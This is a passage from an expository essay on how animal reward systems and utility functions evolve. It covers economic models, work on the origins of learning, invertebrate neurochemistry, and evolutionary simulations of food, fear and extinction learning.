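In Rayo and Robson's version, fitness is y = φ(x, σ), where x is the animal's action and σ is a state of the world that nobody observes directly. Nature has information s about the state, and the animal has separate information t. Nature chooses a utility function based on s, and the animal then takes the action that maximises its expected utility given t.

If the animal knew s as well as t, the best utility function would simply be fitness. If utility could depend on every detail of t, it could be 1 for the right action and 0 for all others, and the animal would be an automaton. Rayo and Robson find both unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects the health of their children, for example, but mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. For the remaining case, where the animal does not know s and its utility does not depend on t, they prove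 that under certain conditions a utility function of the form

U = y + α(x, s)

leads the animal to the best action given both pieces of information. The term α attaches reward directly to what the animal does. They also show that utility equal to fitness alone almost never achieves this.

Suppose x is the amount of fat an animal puts on before winter, σ is the amount the winter turns out to require, and fitness falls with the square of the error, so y = −(x − σ)². Ancestral experience points to s = 10 grams, while this autumn's weather points to t = 16. Let λ be the precision of the inherited estimate as a share of the two estimates' combined precision (precision is one divided by the variance). The best choice is λs + (1 − λ)t, and Rayo and Robson show that this utility function produces it:

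U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

If the two estimates are equally precise, λ is 1/2 and the best choice is 13 grams. An animal that cared only about fitness would choose 16, because it doesn't know s. The second term makes departing from 10 grams unpleasant, so the animal chooses 13 instead. If the inherited estimate is nine times as precise as the animal's own, λ is 0.9, the weight on the second term rises from 1 to 9, and the animal chooses 10.6.

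An animal that stops at 13 grams is maximising its offspring given all the information taken together, even though by its own estimate it is giving some up. So if an animal seems to sacrifice reproduction for comfort or food, that does not by itself show that its rewards are badly aligned with fitness.

Rayo and Robson apply the idea to a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the many river crossings are more dangerous in total. The hiker rarely has a good reason to approach a polar bear, so a strong inherited fear of bears does little harm. But the hiker often has good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the river, so it makes sense to rely more on the hiker's judgement.

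The paper is a preliminary draft. In its model, utility still includes y, so the animal has to form expectations about its own offspring, which few species can plausibly do. The small-sample argument does not assume this ability.

### Rewards that correct mistakes

In Rayo and Robson's model, the animal lacks information but reasons perfectly from what it has. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, assume that it also reasons imperfectly. Their animal can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal, and its chance of surviving to breed depends on which it does. It gets a signal about each of the two chances and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even though one signal may be far less reliable than the other. They defend this restriction by arguing that selection can easily increase an animal's taste for carrots a little, but can hardly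 give it knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects.

Surviving to breed gives the animal a utility of 1, and the act of accepting gives it a bonus b. It accepts if b plus its estimate of p exceeds its estimate of q. If it interprets its signals correctly, the best bonus is zero, and it needs no liking for food as such. If it misinterprets them, the best bonus makes it indifferent at the point where accepting and refusing really are equally good on average.

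In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is worthless and can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The best bonus turns out to be 1/3. Averaging over all the cases gives these chances of surviving to breed:

| Animal | Chance of surviving to breed |
|---|---|
| No liking for food as such | 50.0% |
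| Best bonus for eating | 52.5% |
| Full knowledge of p and q | 55.6% |

The liking for food makes up for a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. It also makes the animal eat some meals it should have refused, but removing it would do more harm than good.

A slightly stronger liking changes an animal's behaviour only when the animal is nearly indifferent, so the best strength depends on the mistakes it makes in those cases. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, the animal judges both options correctly on average, but a small penalty for accepting still maximises its fitness. The strength of a reward therefore need not reflect how much the rewarded thing contributes to fitness. They say that courtship needs no reward of its own if an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it.

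They use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose crossing a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise harmless. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but anyone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe gets no warning, and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. So an inborn fear is most useful for dangers that people cannot safely learn about from experience.

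A single liking also has to guide choices in different situations. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak in front of a hunter with one that he would have to hunt for. They suppose that he can judge fairly well whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but judges badly whether he can safely skip a meal, because even many years of plenty do not rule out a famine next year. If he liked steak strongly, he would go on hunts that he rightly thinks unwise, and if he liked it only weakly, he could pass up the meal in front of him. He does better with a moderate liking for steak and an added displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten.

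In one numerical version, the best bonus for eating is 1/8 and the best penalty for passing up visible food is 1/4. The total push towards eating is 3/8 when the food is in view and 1/8 when it isn't. The penalty makes temptation unpleasant even for someone who resists it, so a dieter may go out of his way to avoid food he is sure he would refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this inner conflict is part of a useful design, and that it could exist even if people still lived in the conditions in which they evolved.

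### A signal with a limited range

A brain with perfect information would still have to express the value of its options in signals of limited strength and accuracy. Robson compares the problem to using a voltmeter. If the range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, the needle jumps to the top, so either mistake makes the voltage hard to determine.

The simplest version of his model is an animal that can feel only whether an outcome is high or low, with the cut at some level c. It chooses between two outcomes drawn independently from the same distribution. If one lies above the cut and the other below, it picks the better one. If both lie on the same side, it picks at random and is wrong half the time. When a share F of all outcomes lies below c, the probability of a mistake is

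½F² + ½(1 − F)²

The probability of a mistake is smallest when F is 1/2, so the best place for the cut is the median, where the animal makes a mistake a quarter of the time. (If the size of mistakes matters as well as their number, the best place is the mean.) With N well-placed cuts, the probability falls to 1/(2(N + 1)), which is 5% for nine cuts and 1% for 49.

If conditions improve until 90% of outcomes lie above a single fixed cut, mistakes rise from 25% to 41%, so the cut needs to move with conditions. Robson and Robalino describe a rule that moves the cut up a small step after each outcome above it and down a step after each outcome below it. The cut ends up close to the median, even though the animal knows nothing about the distribution, but they do not claim that this is the best possible rule. Once the cut has caught up, outcomes feel high half the time, as they did before conditions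 improved, even if the animal is now leaving more offspring.

Some evidence suggests that real reward signals work like this. Robson describes recordings by Tremblay and Schultz from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. When a monkey faced its second- and third-favourite rewards, the cue for the second-favourite made many neurons more active. When it faced its favourite and second-favourite, the cue for the favourite had that effect, and the cue for the second-favourite now had an effect like the third's. Behaviour can also shift when rewards change. In an experiment by David Zeaman, rats that switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than if they had always received the large one, and rats that switched the other way ran more slowly than if they had always received the small one. Robson concedes that his explanation of such results may be hard to distinguish from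 other accounts of habit.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) derive both habituation and comparison with others from limits of this kind. In an earlier draft (Rayo and Becker, 2005), they assume that happiness lies between 0 and 1, and that a person cannot rank two actions whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. They ask which happiness function would best help the person tell the most productive action from slightly worse ones. For a broad class of situations, the best function has a single step, with happiness at 0 below a certain level of success and at 1 above it.

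Suppose a person's harvests follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 baskets, and she cannot notice differences in expected happiness below 0.05. One plan yields 100 baskets on average and another yields 105. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no baskets to 1 at 1,000 baskets, the plans would differ by 0.005, too little for her to notice. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 102.5 baskets, the better plan would make her happy about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, a noticeable difference of about 0.2. But the same jump would not help her choose between plans that yield 200 and 205 baskets on average, since both would nearly always make her happy.

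The step therefore has to follow what she can currently expect to achieve. Her own past harvests are evidence of that, so she gets used to success. Her neighbours' harvests are evidence too, since a good harvest next door suggests that the year was good and she could have done well. In Rayo and Becker's model, the step rises with her neighbours' current output but falls with their past output. If her neighbours become permanently richer, she is less happy at first, but the effect fades.

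A moving reference point creates a difficulty for choices with lasting effects. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, study a creature that makes two choices, the first of which affects what the second can achieve. The creature's utility is bounded and it makes mistakes when options feel close, so for the second choice its utility should be steepest around the outcomes that the first choice has made likely. But if the creature foresaw that success would raise its standards, it would have less reason to pursue success. In their model, it is better for the creature not to foresee this rise. The utility that guides its first choice then differs from the utility it later experiences, and it is systematically wrong about how the results will feel.

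The psychologists Schkade and Kahneman found that students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with life, although students in both places reported similar satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that someone who moves to California expecting to be happier may be making a mistake. On Robson and Samuelson's account, a tendency to make such mistaken predictions could still have led to choices that raised fitness.

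### If selection only improves on what exists

These models all work out the best utility function and assume that selection produces it. But selection can only act on the variants that arise, and these may not include the best one. Vromen (2003), in *Why the economic conception of human behaviour might lack a biological basis*, argues that Robson's evolutionary scenarios omit several relevant ideas from evolutionary theory, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

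Robson and Samuelson accept that treating evolution as optimisation is a simplification. They have in mind a process in which utility functions are heritable, the fitness of each one does not depend on how common it is, and mutation supplies enough variety for a type close to the best to appear and take over. Rayo and Becker note that small random changes can leave a population at a local fitness peak, where every nearby variant is worse but a distant one would be better. Their own model has only one peak, but real organisms may face many.

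Much of the argument holds even if selection only favours variants that do better than existing ones. The small-sample argument compares an animal that counts its offspring with one that inherits a preference, and neither has to be the best possible animal. A liking for food can also grow in small steps. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that selection only has to make the animal like steak a little more. In their example, a bonus of only 0.1 raises the chance of surviving to breed from 50% to about 51.4%, which is more than half of the gain from the best bonus, and each further increase up to 1/3 helps. Similarly, moving a badly placed cut from the 80th percentile to the 70th reduces mistakes from 34% to 29%.

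We have no reason to expect a real animal to weigh inherited information by exactly λ/(1 − λ), or to have a happiness function with a perfect step. Useful variants may never arise, and Haldane showed that most variants with a small advantage die out by chance. Rayo and Robson add that other arrangements could in theory have led to equally good choices, so the one people have may be a harmless accident of history.

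### Good design and plain error

A reward that departs from fitness may still be the best available design, the optimal reward function among those that selection could have reached. A reward can also depart from fitness through plain error, when a reachable alternative would have done better in the same environments but never arose or never spread. In the simulations of Singh and colleagues, the best penalty for thirst was good design and a much larger one would have been an error. (A reward may also have been good design in conditions that have since changed.)

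Some oddities in reward signals are by-products of a useful mechanism. The animal described earlier moves its cut up a step after a high outcome and down a step after a low one. In a steady environment, half of all outcomes feel high. If outcomes improve by a fifth of a step each period, the cut has to go up 60% of the time and down 40% to keep pace, so 60% of outcomes feel high. The animal is happier while outcomes are improving because its cut lags behind them. In Robson and Robalino's model, this preference for growth has no use of its own and is a side effect of the useful way the cut adjusts. They suggest that a preference of this kind may help explain why the wages of intercity bus drivers rise with years of service, although long experience seems to do little to improve their work.

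It can be hard to tell whether a behavior is an adaptation or a mistake. People often choose a small reward now over a larger one later, but reverse their choice if both rewards move further into the future. Robson reports an explanation by Bateson and Kacelnik, in which animals compare rewards per unit of time, as if they could take the same option repeatedly. Suppose an animal can have 2 units of food after one minute or 3 units after three minutes, and adds one minute to each delay for the wait before it can choose again. The rates are 2/2 = 1 and 3/4 = 0.75, so it takes the smaller reward. If both delays are ten minutes longer, the rates are 2/12 (about 0.17) and 3/14 (about 0.21), so it prefers the larger one. Comparing rates is sensible if the opportunity keeps returning, but a mistake if it comes only once.

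Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the same impatience could be useful. The pleasure of eating comes at once, while the consequences that the animal judges badly come later, so giving extra weight to the present strengthens the inherited reward where the animal's own judgement is poor. If they are right, an animal without this bias would have left fewer offspring in its ancestral environments, whereas Bateson and Kacelnik's explanation implies that it would have done at least as well as an animal with the bias, and better whenever an opportunity came only once.

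## How a reward system can arise in the first place

The economists' models start with an animal that already acts on utility, and the simulations by Singh and colleagues start with one that already learns from reward. Neither explains how animals came to learn from reward. Learning from consequences is useful only if something in the animal can already tell good consequences from bad ones, and it isn't obvious how that ability could have evolved before there was learning for it to guide.

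### The regress argument

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that learning can influence the direction of evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Animals that learn a useful habit survive, and selection can then favour descendants that show more of the habit from birth. This works only if animals learn good habits rather than bad ones. Baldwin took it as a "fact of physiology" that they keep up beneficial stimulation and break off harmful stimulation.

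In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), Batali and Grundy reply that evolution had to produce this tendency too. An animal can feel pleasure in beneficial conditions only if it has a mechanism that responds to them. Models of Baldwin's idea often left that mechanism out. In Hinton and Nowlan's well-known 1987 simulation, for example, the experimenters decided when a learner had found the right answer and should stop.

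Part of the mechanism must be inborn. Learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if something evaluates the changes. If the animal learned how to evaluate them, that earlier learning needed an evaluator too. This chain cannot go back forever, so the animal must have inherited at least one evaluator. For the fruit bat, the chain runs from ridge to tree to sugar, which the bat never had to learn to like.

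The argument requires only one inherited evaluator, on which an animal could build hundreds of learned rewards. It doesn't show that this evaluator promotes fitness, since a bat born liking gravel would end the regress just as well as one born liking sugar.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes a possible exception. It draws on theories in which a kind of natural selection takes place inside the brain. Patterns of neural activity spread to neighbouring circuits with small variations, and the more successful patterns spread further. If some of those patterns encoded reward functions, an animal could evolve new reward functions within its own lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon describe these mechanisms as hypothetical. Even if brains do work this way, something still has to determine which patterns count as successful.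 The paper reports a suggestion that the striatum, part of the brain's existing reward system, does this. If so, the regress still ends in an inherited evaluator, one step further back.

### When learning would spread

Suppose an animal has a choice that it faces many times, and that always taking the better option instead of the worse one would add d offspring to its lifetime total. Its inborn behaviour picks the better option a share p of the time. A mutant that can learn starts out with the same behaviour, spends a fraction f of its life learning, and from then on picks the better option a share q of the time. The value of q depends on how often its evaluator ranks the two options correctly. If the machinery for learning costs c offspring, the mutant has more offspring on average than the others only if

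(1 − f)(q − p)d > c

Let d = 1, f = 0.2 and c = 0.04. If the inborn behaviour is no better than chance (p = 0.5), the mutant needs q above 0.55. If the inborn behaviour is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), the mutant needs q above 0.85. A mutant whose evaluator is no better than chance (q = 0.5) loses 0.04 offspring in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

If learning spread because it was useful, its evaluator must already have been improving behaviour on average when it first appeared. That gives some reason to expect that the reward systems of living animals descend from ones that were at least somewhat aligned with fitness. The constraint is weak, though, because q covers only the choices that the animal's ancestors faced, and an evaluator could meet it while being badly wrong about everything else. The evaluator also had to improve only on earlier behaviour, which may have been poor.

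The inference fails if learning spread for some other reason. Chance can carry a slightly harmful variant through a small population. Learning could also have been a by-product. Connections between nerve cells might first have changed with use because this kept reflexes accurate as the body grew, say, and the same changes might incidentally have made behaviour depend on its consequences. If that original use added b offspring, the condition would become

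b + (1 − f)(q − p)d > c

If b is 0.3, the mutant with the coin-toss evaluator and good inborn behaviour would still have a net advantage of 0.02 offspring. Learning could then spread even though it made behaviour worse. This history is conjecture, and it would be unstable, because any later mutant that kept the original benefit but lost the bad learning would gain 0.28 offspring. But it shows that the first evaluator did not logically have to be aligned with fitness.

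### Borrowing an evaluator from reflexes

A reward system is more likely to have a good evaluator from the start if it reuses one that selection had already shaped for another job. Animals can approach food and avoid heat without learning anything. A nerve cell that triggers approach when it detects food already separates good from bad, and ancestors whose cells did this wrongly left fewer offspring.

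Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, describes how a reward system could have arisen, starting with the early bilaterians, the ancestors of all animals with a left and a right side, including worms, insects and vertebrates. He proposes that their sensory neurons had inherited, fixed responses to particular stimuli, some triggering approach and others avoidance. Hunger strengthened the response to food. An animal like this can find its way around quite well by moving forward while the smell of food gets stronger and turning when it fades.

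Learning could then have begun as a change in the strength of these responses. In Bennett's example, an animal that feels pain in the light comes to avoid light more. He suggests that dopamine at first kept the animal searching nearby after the smell of food had gone. In early vertebrates, the older approach and avoidance neurons came to control the release of dopamine, which strengthened connections elsewhere in the brain. Other circuits learned to predict this release and cancel the expected part, leaving a reward prediction error. Bennett calls his account a model rather than a theory, meaning a useful approximation that does not claim to explain everything.

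Borrowing a reflex's evaluator also makes the condition for spreading easier to meet. When the food is right there, the reflex already picks the better option most of the time, so learning can add little. But the reflex doesn't respond to cues that come before the food, such as a landmark on the way to it, so inborn behaviour there is close to chance. An animal that uses the same evaluator to connect the landmark with the taste of food can do much better. If so, learned rewards were part of what made learning useful. A borrowed evaluator might still work badly for learning. Avoiding light is harmless as a reflex if an animal can always turn back, but an animal that learned from the same signal might abandon a good feeding place because it was bright.

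The evidence for this history comes from animals alive today. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that molluscs, flatworms and nematodes, like vertebrates, show associative learning, in which an animal connects a cue or an action with its outcome. This learning is also similar in its details. Flatworms, honeybees, molluscs and rats all show either blocking or the closely related effect of overshadowing. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that is later added to the light. In overshadowing, a stronger cue reduces learning about a weaker one.

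The simplest explanation is that all these animals inherited learning from a common ancestor. But separate lineages often evolve similar solutions, as Bennett emphasises, and any efficient learner might show blocking, because a cue that adds no information is not worth learning about. The similarity is good evidence that learning is old and widespread, but weaker evidence that it began only once. If jellyfish and anemones, which are not bilaterians, can also form associations, learning either began before the first bilaterians or arose more than once.

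The chemistry is harder to interpret. Besides dopamine, insects use octopamine, the invertebrate counterpart of noradrenaline. *Roles of octopamine and dopamine in appetitive and aversive memory acquisition* reports that, in crickets, drugs that block octopamine impaired only learning from reward, while drugs that block dopamine impaired only learning from punishment. Work on honeybees suggests the same. But studies of genetically modified fruit flies concluded that separate groups of dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment.

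Octopamine's role in learning in crabs partly resembles its role in crickets. *Contrasting Role of Octopamine in Appetitive and Aversive Learning in the Crab* (Kaczer and Maldonado, 2009) reports that drugs that block octopamine prevented crabs from forming a memory of reward, and that extra octopamine strengthened that memory when the reward was minimal. Octopamine injected soon after training weakened the memory of an unpleasant event.

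So no single chemical has always signaled reward. These animals may instead share the way the system works. *Roles of Octopamine and Dopamine Neurons for Mediating Appetitive and Aversive Signals* concludes that octopamine neurons in crickets signal reward prediction errors, as dopamine neurons in mammals are thought to, and proposes that insects and mammals have kept the same basic principles of associative learning. The similarity could have come from a shared ancestor that had such a system, or the two lineages could have separately evolved similar systems using the same set of chemicals.

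*A valuation based theory of learning's origin and development* notes that the chemicals involved in pleasure and pain in mammals, including dopamine and serotonin, also occur in jellyfish and their relatives, and possibly in sponges, which have no neurons. The article considers this strong evidence that animals used these chemicals to evaluate things long before complex brains existed. However, the presence of a chemical in an ancient lineage shows only that the material for a reward signal was available, and little about whether any animal used it as one. Glutamate makes sponges contract, for instance, but a contraction does not by itself require evaluation. Even in animals that learn, the same family of chemicals has many other functions. Serotonin influences dominance in fruit flies and makes crayfish avoid light, and both serotonin and dopamine affect how readily honeybees sting, according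 to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*.

### Evaluators that start out random

Batali and Grundy also tested whether a useful evaluator can evolve from nothing. Their worlds have 16 states and four actions. Each state adds 1 to fitness, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, and a fixed rule determines which state each action leads to. An agent sees the number of its current state as four binary digits but never receives information about fitness.

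The simplest learners have two small neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other is the evaluator, which gives each new state a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action in that state, and otherwise less likely. The evaluator stays fixed for life. (In an earlier simulation by Ackley and Littman, which Batali and Grundy took as their starting point, the evaluator could read the agent's health and energy directly.)

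Each population had 60 agents, and in the first generation all connections in both networks had random strengths. Fitter agents had more offspring, which inherited the connection strengths their parents were born with, plus mutations. In each round of experience, an agent met every state once. Batali and Grundy ran each condition ten times and compared the learners with agents that had no evaluator and could not learn. The table gives average fitness at generation 200.

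| World | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning | Correlation of evaluator with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 | just over 0.7 |
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 | about 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 | about 0.4 |

Learning clearly helped in small-world. In mod-inc it made no significant difference. In count-flip, 100 rounds of learning slightly reduced fitness, and the difference after 500 rounds was not significant.

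A reward system is more likely to evolve when a good evaluator is easier to evolve than good actions. In small-world, the fitness of a state depends only on its last two binary digits, so an evaluator can be simple. The right action is harder to work out because it also depends on a rule that repeats in threes. A good evaluator could therefore evolve, and agents could use it to learn the actions. In mod-inc, fitness depends on the remainder when the state's number is divided by three, which is hard to work out from binary digits, so good evaluators were nearly as hard to evolve as good actions. In count-flip, good actions were fairly easy to evolve directly. In every world, the early mistakes an agent makes while learning also lower its fitness, which is averaged over its whole life.

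Even the result in small-world depends on which agents are compared. Batali and Grundy also built a second type of agent that could not learn, which scored each available action and took the one with the highest score. These agents reached 0.536 in small-world, about 70% of the way from 0.441 to 0.576. When agents that chose actions this way also learned for 500 rounds, their fitness did not change significantly in small-world and fell in the other two worlds, from 0.771 to 0.616 in count-flip and from 0.594 to 0.430 in mod-inc.

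The learners' inborn behaviour also improved, as Baldwin predicted. In a longer run with the second type of learner, agents at generation 400 did better before any learning than agents at generation 20 did after 100 rounds of it. When Batali and Grundy gave every newborn of the simpler type a random action network, so that it could improve only by learning, evaluators became about as accurate as before but fitness was significantly lower, so part of the learners' success came from inherited behaviour.

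These simulations do not test whether learning would spread, because learners and non-learners evolved in separate populations. Learners had to learn however bad their evaluators were, so the experiment is closer to the by-product scenario, in which learning is already present for some other reason. In small-world, the first generation gained nothing from learning, but by generation 20 learning was improving behaviour. A population that has to learn can therefore acquire a useful evaluator quickly, but it does not always do so. In count-flip and mod-inc, the second type of learner still had evaluators that barely correlated with fitness after 100 rounds per lifetime.

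### Useful distortions

A correlation of about 0.7 leaves plenty of room for error, and Batali and Grundy examined the errors. They print all the scores and actions of one simple learner from generation 200 in small-world. Before learning, its most likely action led to a good state from five of the 16 states and to a bad state from four. After learning, those counts were ten and zero. The most good outcomes possible is 12, because no action leads to a good state from the other four states.

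The agent's evaluator gave the four good states scores close to 1 and the four bad states low scores. But it also gave high scores to three of the eight neutral states (2, 10 and 14). Across all 16 states, its scores correlated with fitness at 0.71.

Overrating a neutral state can help the agent avoid a bad one. From state 12, two actions lead to state 13, which is bad, and the others lead to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. Like the animal that can feel only whether an outcome is high or low, the agent treats every result as either a success or a failure. If its evaluator gave high scores only to good states, every action from state 12 would count as a failure, and the agent would not learn which ones to avoid. Because the evaluator overrates state 14, the agent learns to go there and stays out of state 13.

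The same errors also did some harm. This agent could have reached a good state from two states, 7 and 11, but in both cases it had learned to go to one of the overrated neutral states instead.

Batali and Grundy found almost identical scores in a learner of the second type. They suggest that overrated states also help this learner by attracting it, so that it spends more time in a small part of its world and learns that part better.

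The distortions were stranger in a third type of learner, which learns to predict the next state and then uses its evaluator to score the prediction. One such agent inherited a strong tendency to predict 1 as the first binary digit, so it expected state 10 when it was about to reach state 2. This made almost all its predictions wrong but did little harm, because states 2 and 10 have the same fitness, as do the other pairs it confused. The tendency also meant that its evaluator had to score only eight states instead of 16. Over the generations, these learners' predictions became slightly less accurate while their fitness rose, even though they were trained on what actually happened. Batali and Grundy attribute this to early evaluators being so poor that accurate predictions brought no advantage. Each network then adapted to the other's errors.

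Batali and Grundy's results show that an inaccurate evaluator can be good enough to make learning beneficial, and that its errors may make sense only when considered with the rest of the animal. The results don't establish their stronger claim that accurate representations seem to have no adaptive benefit in their worlds. They examined individual agents and explained how particular errors could help, but they did not give an agent a perfectly accurate evaluator and check whether its fitness fell.

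### Food and movement

In Batali and Grundy's simulations, a program calculated each agent's fitness and chose the parents. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth*, removed that step. Their agents live together in a two-dimensional world and have a store of energy. Eating adds to it, while moving and staying alive use it up. Only energy determines who reproduces. Agents with little are more likely to die, and agents with a lot are more likely to have a child, which takes 40% of the parent's energy.

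Each agent's reward is

reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

A child inherits the two weights, w_food and w_act, with random changes, but it learns how to behave from scratch. The weights started close to zero, so the first agents' rewards were close to zero whatever they did. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps each, which gave 300 to 400 generations.

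The weight on food became positive in nearly all agents, and usually exceeded 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. Mutation alone would have spread the weights in every direction, so selection produced this pattern. Because moving uses energy, Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to evolve a dislike of it. Agents evolved a slight dislike in three runs, but a strong liking in the other two.

Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for movement helps newborn agents find their first food. A reward for food gives a newborn no information until it has eaten, whereas a reward for movement makes it explore until it finds some. They add that the same reward may hinder an agent once it knows how to forage. Movement could also supply much of the reward an agent learns from. Agents ate only about once every thousand steps, so even a small reward for each step of movement could add up to more than the reward for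 eating.

Kanagawa and Doya then varied how hard it was to find food, while keeping the rate at which food reappeared the same:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Reward for food | Reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, so food is sparser | 5,718 | Positive | Somewhat lower than in the standard world |
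| Smaller, so food is denser | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food concentrated in the centre | 74,318 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Food moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Little evolved where food was easy to find. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, because an agent that constantly bumps into food does well whatever it finds rewarding. But agents in the small world also lived about 19 times as long as those in the standard world, so they must have gone through far fewer generations in the same ten million steps. That may explain part of the difference.

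In another experiment, some of the food was poor or poisonous, and agents could tell it apart from normal food. Normal food gave 1 unit of energy and poor food gave 0.2. Poison took away 0.4 or 0.6 units (the paper gives both figures). The reward for normal food became strongly positive, as before. The reward for poor food varied from mostly negative to positive, even though eating it was always a gain. Disliking poor food may have helped agents concentrate on normal food. The reward for poison was positive in most runs.

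A reward function can evolve to value the most important things correctly while still assigning the wrong value to something that does real but limited harm. These agents found poison rewarding and still survived, because normal food was more rewarding to them and about three times as plentiful. Kanagawa and Doya compare the variation in less important rewards to differences in personal taste.

These simulations start at a later stage than the regress argument does. The agents already have an effective learning algorithm, senses that recognise food, and a reward signal that can depend on food, so evolution only has to find the weights. The results show that birth and death alone can turn a meaningless reward signal into a useful one, but they do not explain how the signal and the learning arose.

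### Fear and company

Kanagawa and Doya later added predators in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025). Both species learned from inherited rewards, which now included rewards for seeing prey and for seeing predators. A negative reward for seeing a predator works like fear. An individual cannot learn from being eaten, so an inherited evaluator should be especially valuable here.

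Fear usually evolved among the prey, but in two of five runs, most prey ended up finding the sight of predators rewarding. In both of those runs, they also evolved a strong liking for the sight of other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made individual fear less necessary.

In one run in which most prey were afraid of predators, the population had split into two lineages by about halfway through. Prey in one lineage mostly found predators attractive and formed larger groups. Prey in the other disliked both predators and other prey, were more often alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lineages coexisted for several million steps before the fearful one became more numerous. The same predators had therefore selected for two quite different reward functions, each of which worked well enough to last a long time.

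Conditions mattered too. When predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily, prey evolved both stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. When food was more plentiful, fear was less common and most prey found predators rewarding. (That last result deserves some caution, because one species or the other kept dying out in the rich world, and Kanagawa and Doya could use only five of their 13 runs.)

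Even the reward for eating became negative in most runs among predators with large mouths. In a run where these predators strongly liked food and the sight of prey, the prey population collapsed and the predators died out. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may have kept other populations from destroying their food supply. That would benefit all the predators in the area, including those that ate freely, so the suggestion needs more explanation than Kanagawa and Doya give. Predators with large mouths may also have caught enough prey just by running into them, which would have made a reward for eating less important.

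Finally, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. In all five runs that did not end in extinction, agents evolved a liking for the sight of pitfalls. Many agents died near the pitfalls, but uneaten food had built up there and some agents survived three or four falls, so approaching them was a risky way to get enough food to reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya think agents evolved a fear of predators but not of pitfalls because predators hunt, kill and multiply. But the two experiments also differed in where the food was, and Kanagawa and Doya did not run a version without the extra food around the pitfalls.

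## How rewards learned in a lifetime stay tied to innate ones, or break loose

Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherited their rewards for the sight of predators and pitfalls, but real animals have to learn what most sights and sounds are worth. A tone means nothing to a newborn rat. If food regularly follows the tone, the rat comes to find the tone itself rewarding and will learn to press a lever that produces only the tone. How long the tone stays rewarding depends mainly on whether food keeps following it.

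### When the food stops

Suppose food gives a rat a reward of 1, and long training has brought the tone's value to 1 as well. An experimenter then disconnects the feeder and gives the rat a new lever that sounds the tone. With the same settings as for the fruit bat (a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9), this happens:

| Press | Error on hearing the tone | New value of pressing | Error when no food comes | New value of the tone |
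|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.225 | 0.338 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.225 | 0.225 | −0.125 | 0.063 |

The rat learns a new action from its first press, although the lever has never produced food. The tone's value halves each time no food follows, and the value of pressing later falls too. Psychologists call this decline extinction. It starts with the signal closest to the missing food and moves backwards, so learned rewards further from the food last longer. After four presses, the tone has lost 94% of its value, while pressing has lost only half of its peak value.

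Real extinction is slower and less complete. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, points out that dopamine neurons' firing drops much less when an expected reward fails to arrive than it rises when an unexpected one does. For example, if the rat registered negative errors at a fifth of their size, the tone's value would take seven trials to halve instead of one.

A response that has died out can also return, for example after the animal gets some free food. If extinction had erased the tone's value, the rat would have to learn it again from the beginning. Redish thinks that models of extinction need an additional mechanism, such as one that lets the animal treat the tone without food as a new situation. The old value could then survive extinction and guide behaviour again if the animal takes the old situation to have returned.

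### Reinforcers as predictors of fitness

The table takes it for granted that food is rewarding. Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, try to connect learning to fitness in a single equation. They apply the Price equation twice, once to differences between individuals and once to changes in behaviour within one individual's life. Within a life, the equation replaces fitness with a statistical predictor of it, such as food. Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-based estimates for operant selection*, write the result, called the covariance-based law of effect, as

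change in behaviour due to selection = β × Cov(b, p)

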